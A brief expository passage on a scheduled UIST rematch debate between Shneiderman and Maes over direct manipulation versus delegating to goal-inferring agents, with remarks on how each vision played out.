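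The organisers of UIST, a conference on user interface technology, scheduled a rematch between Shneiderman and Maes for 4 November 2026 in Detroit, with Cliff Lampe of the University of Michigan as moderator. In their announcement, they ask much the same question that was debated in 1997, whether people should act directly on visible objects or delegate to systems that infer their goals. They say that neither side "won", because direct manipulation remained the foundation of graphical and touch interfaces while Maes's agents became real under other names. That is a fair description of the products, but Shneiderman's interfaces were already in wide use when he defended them, while most of what Maes described took another quarter of a century to arrive.
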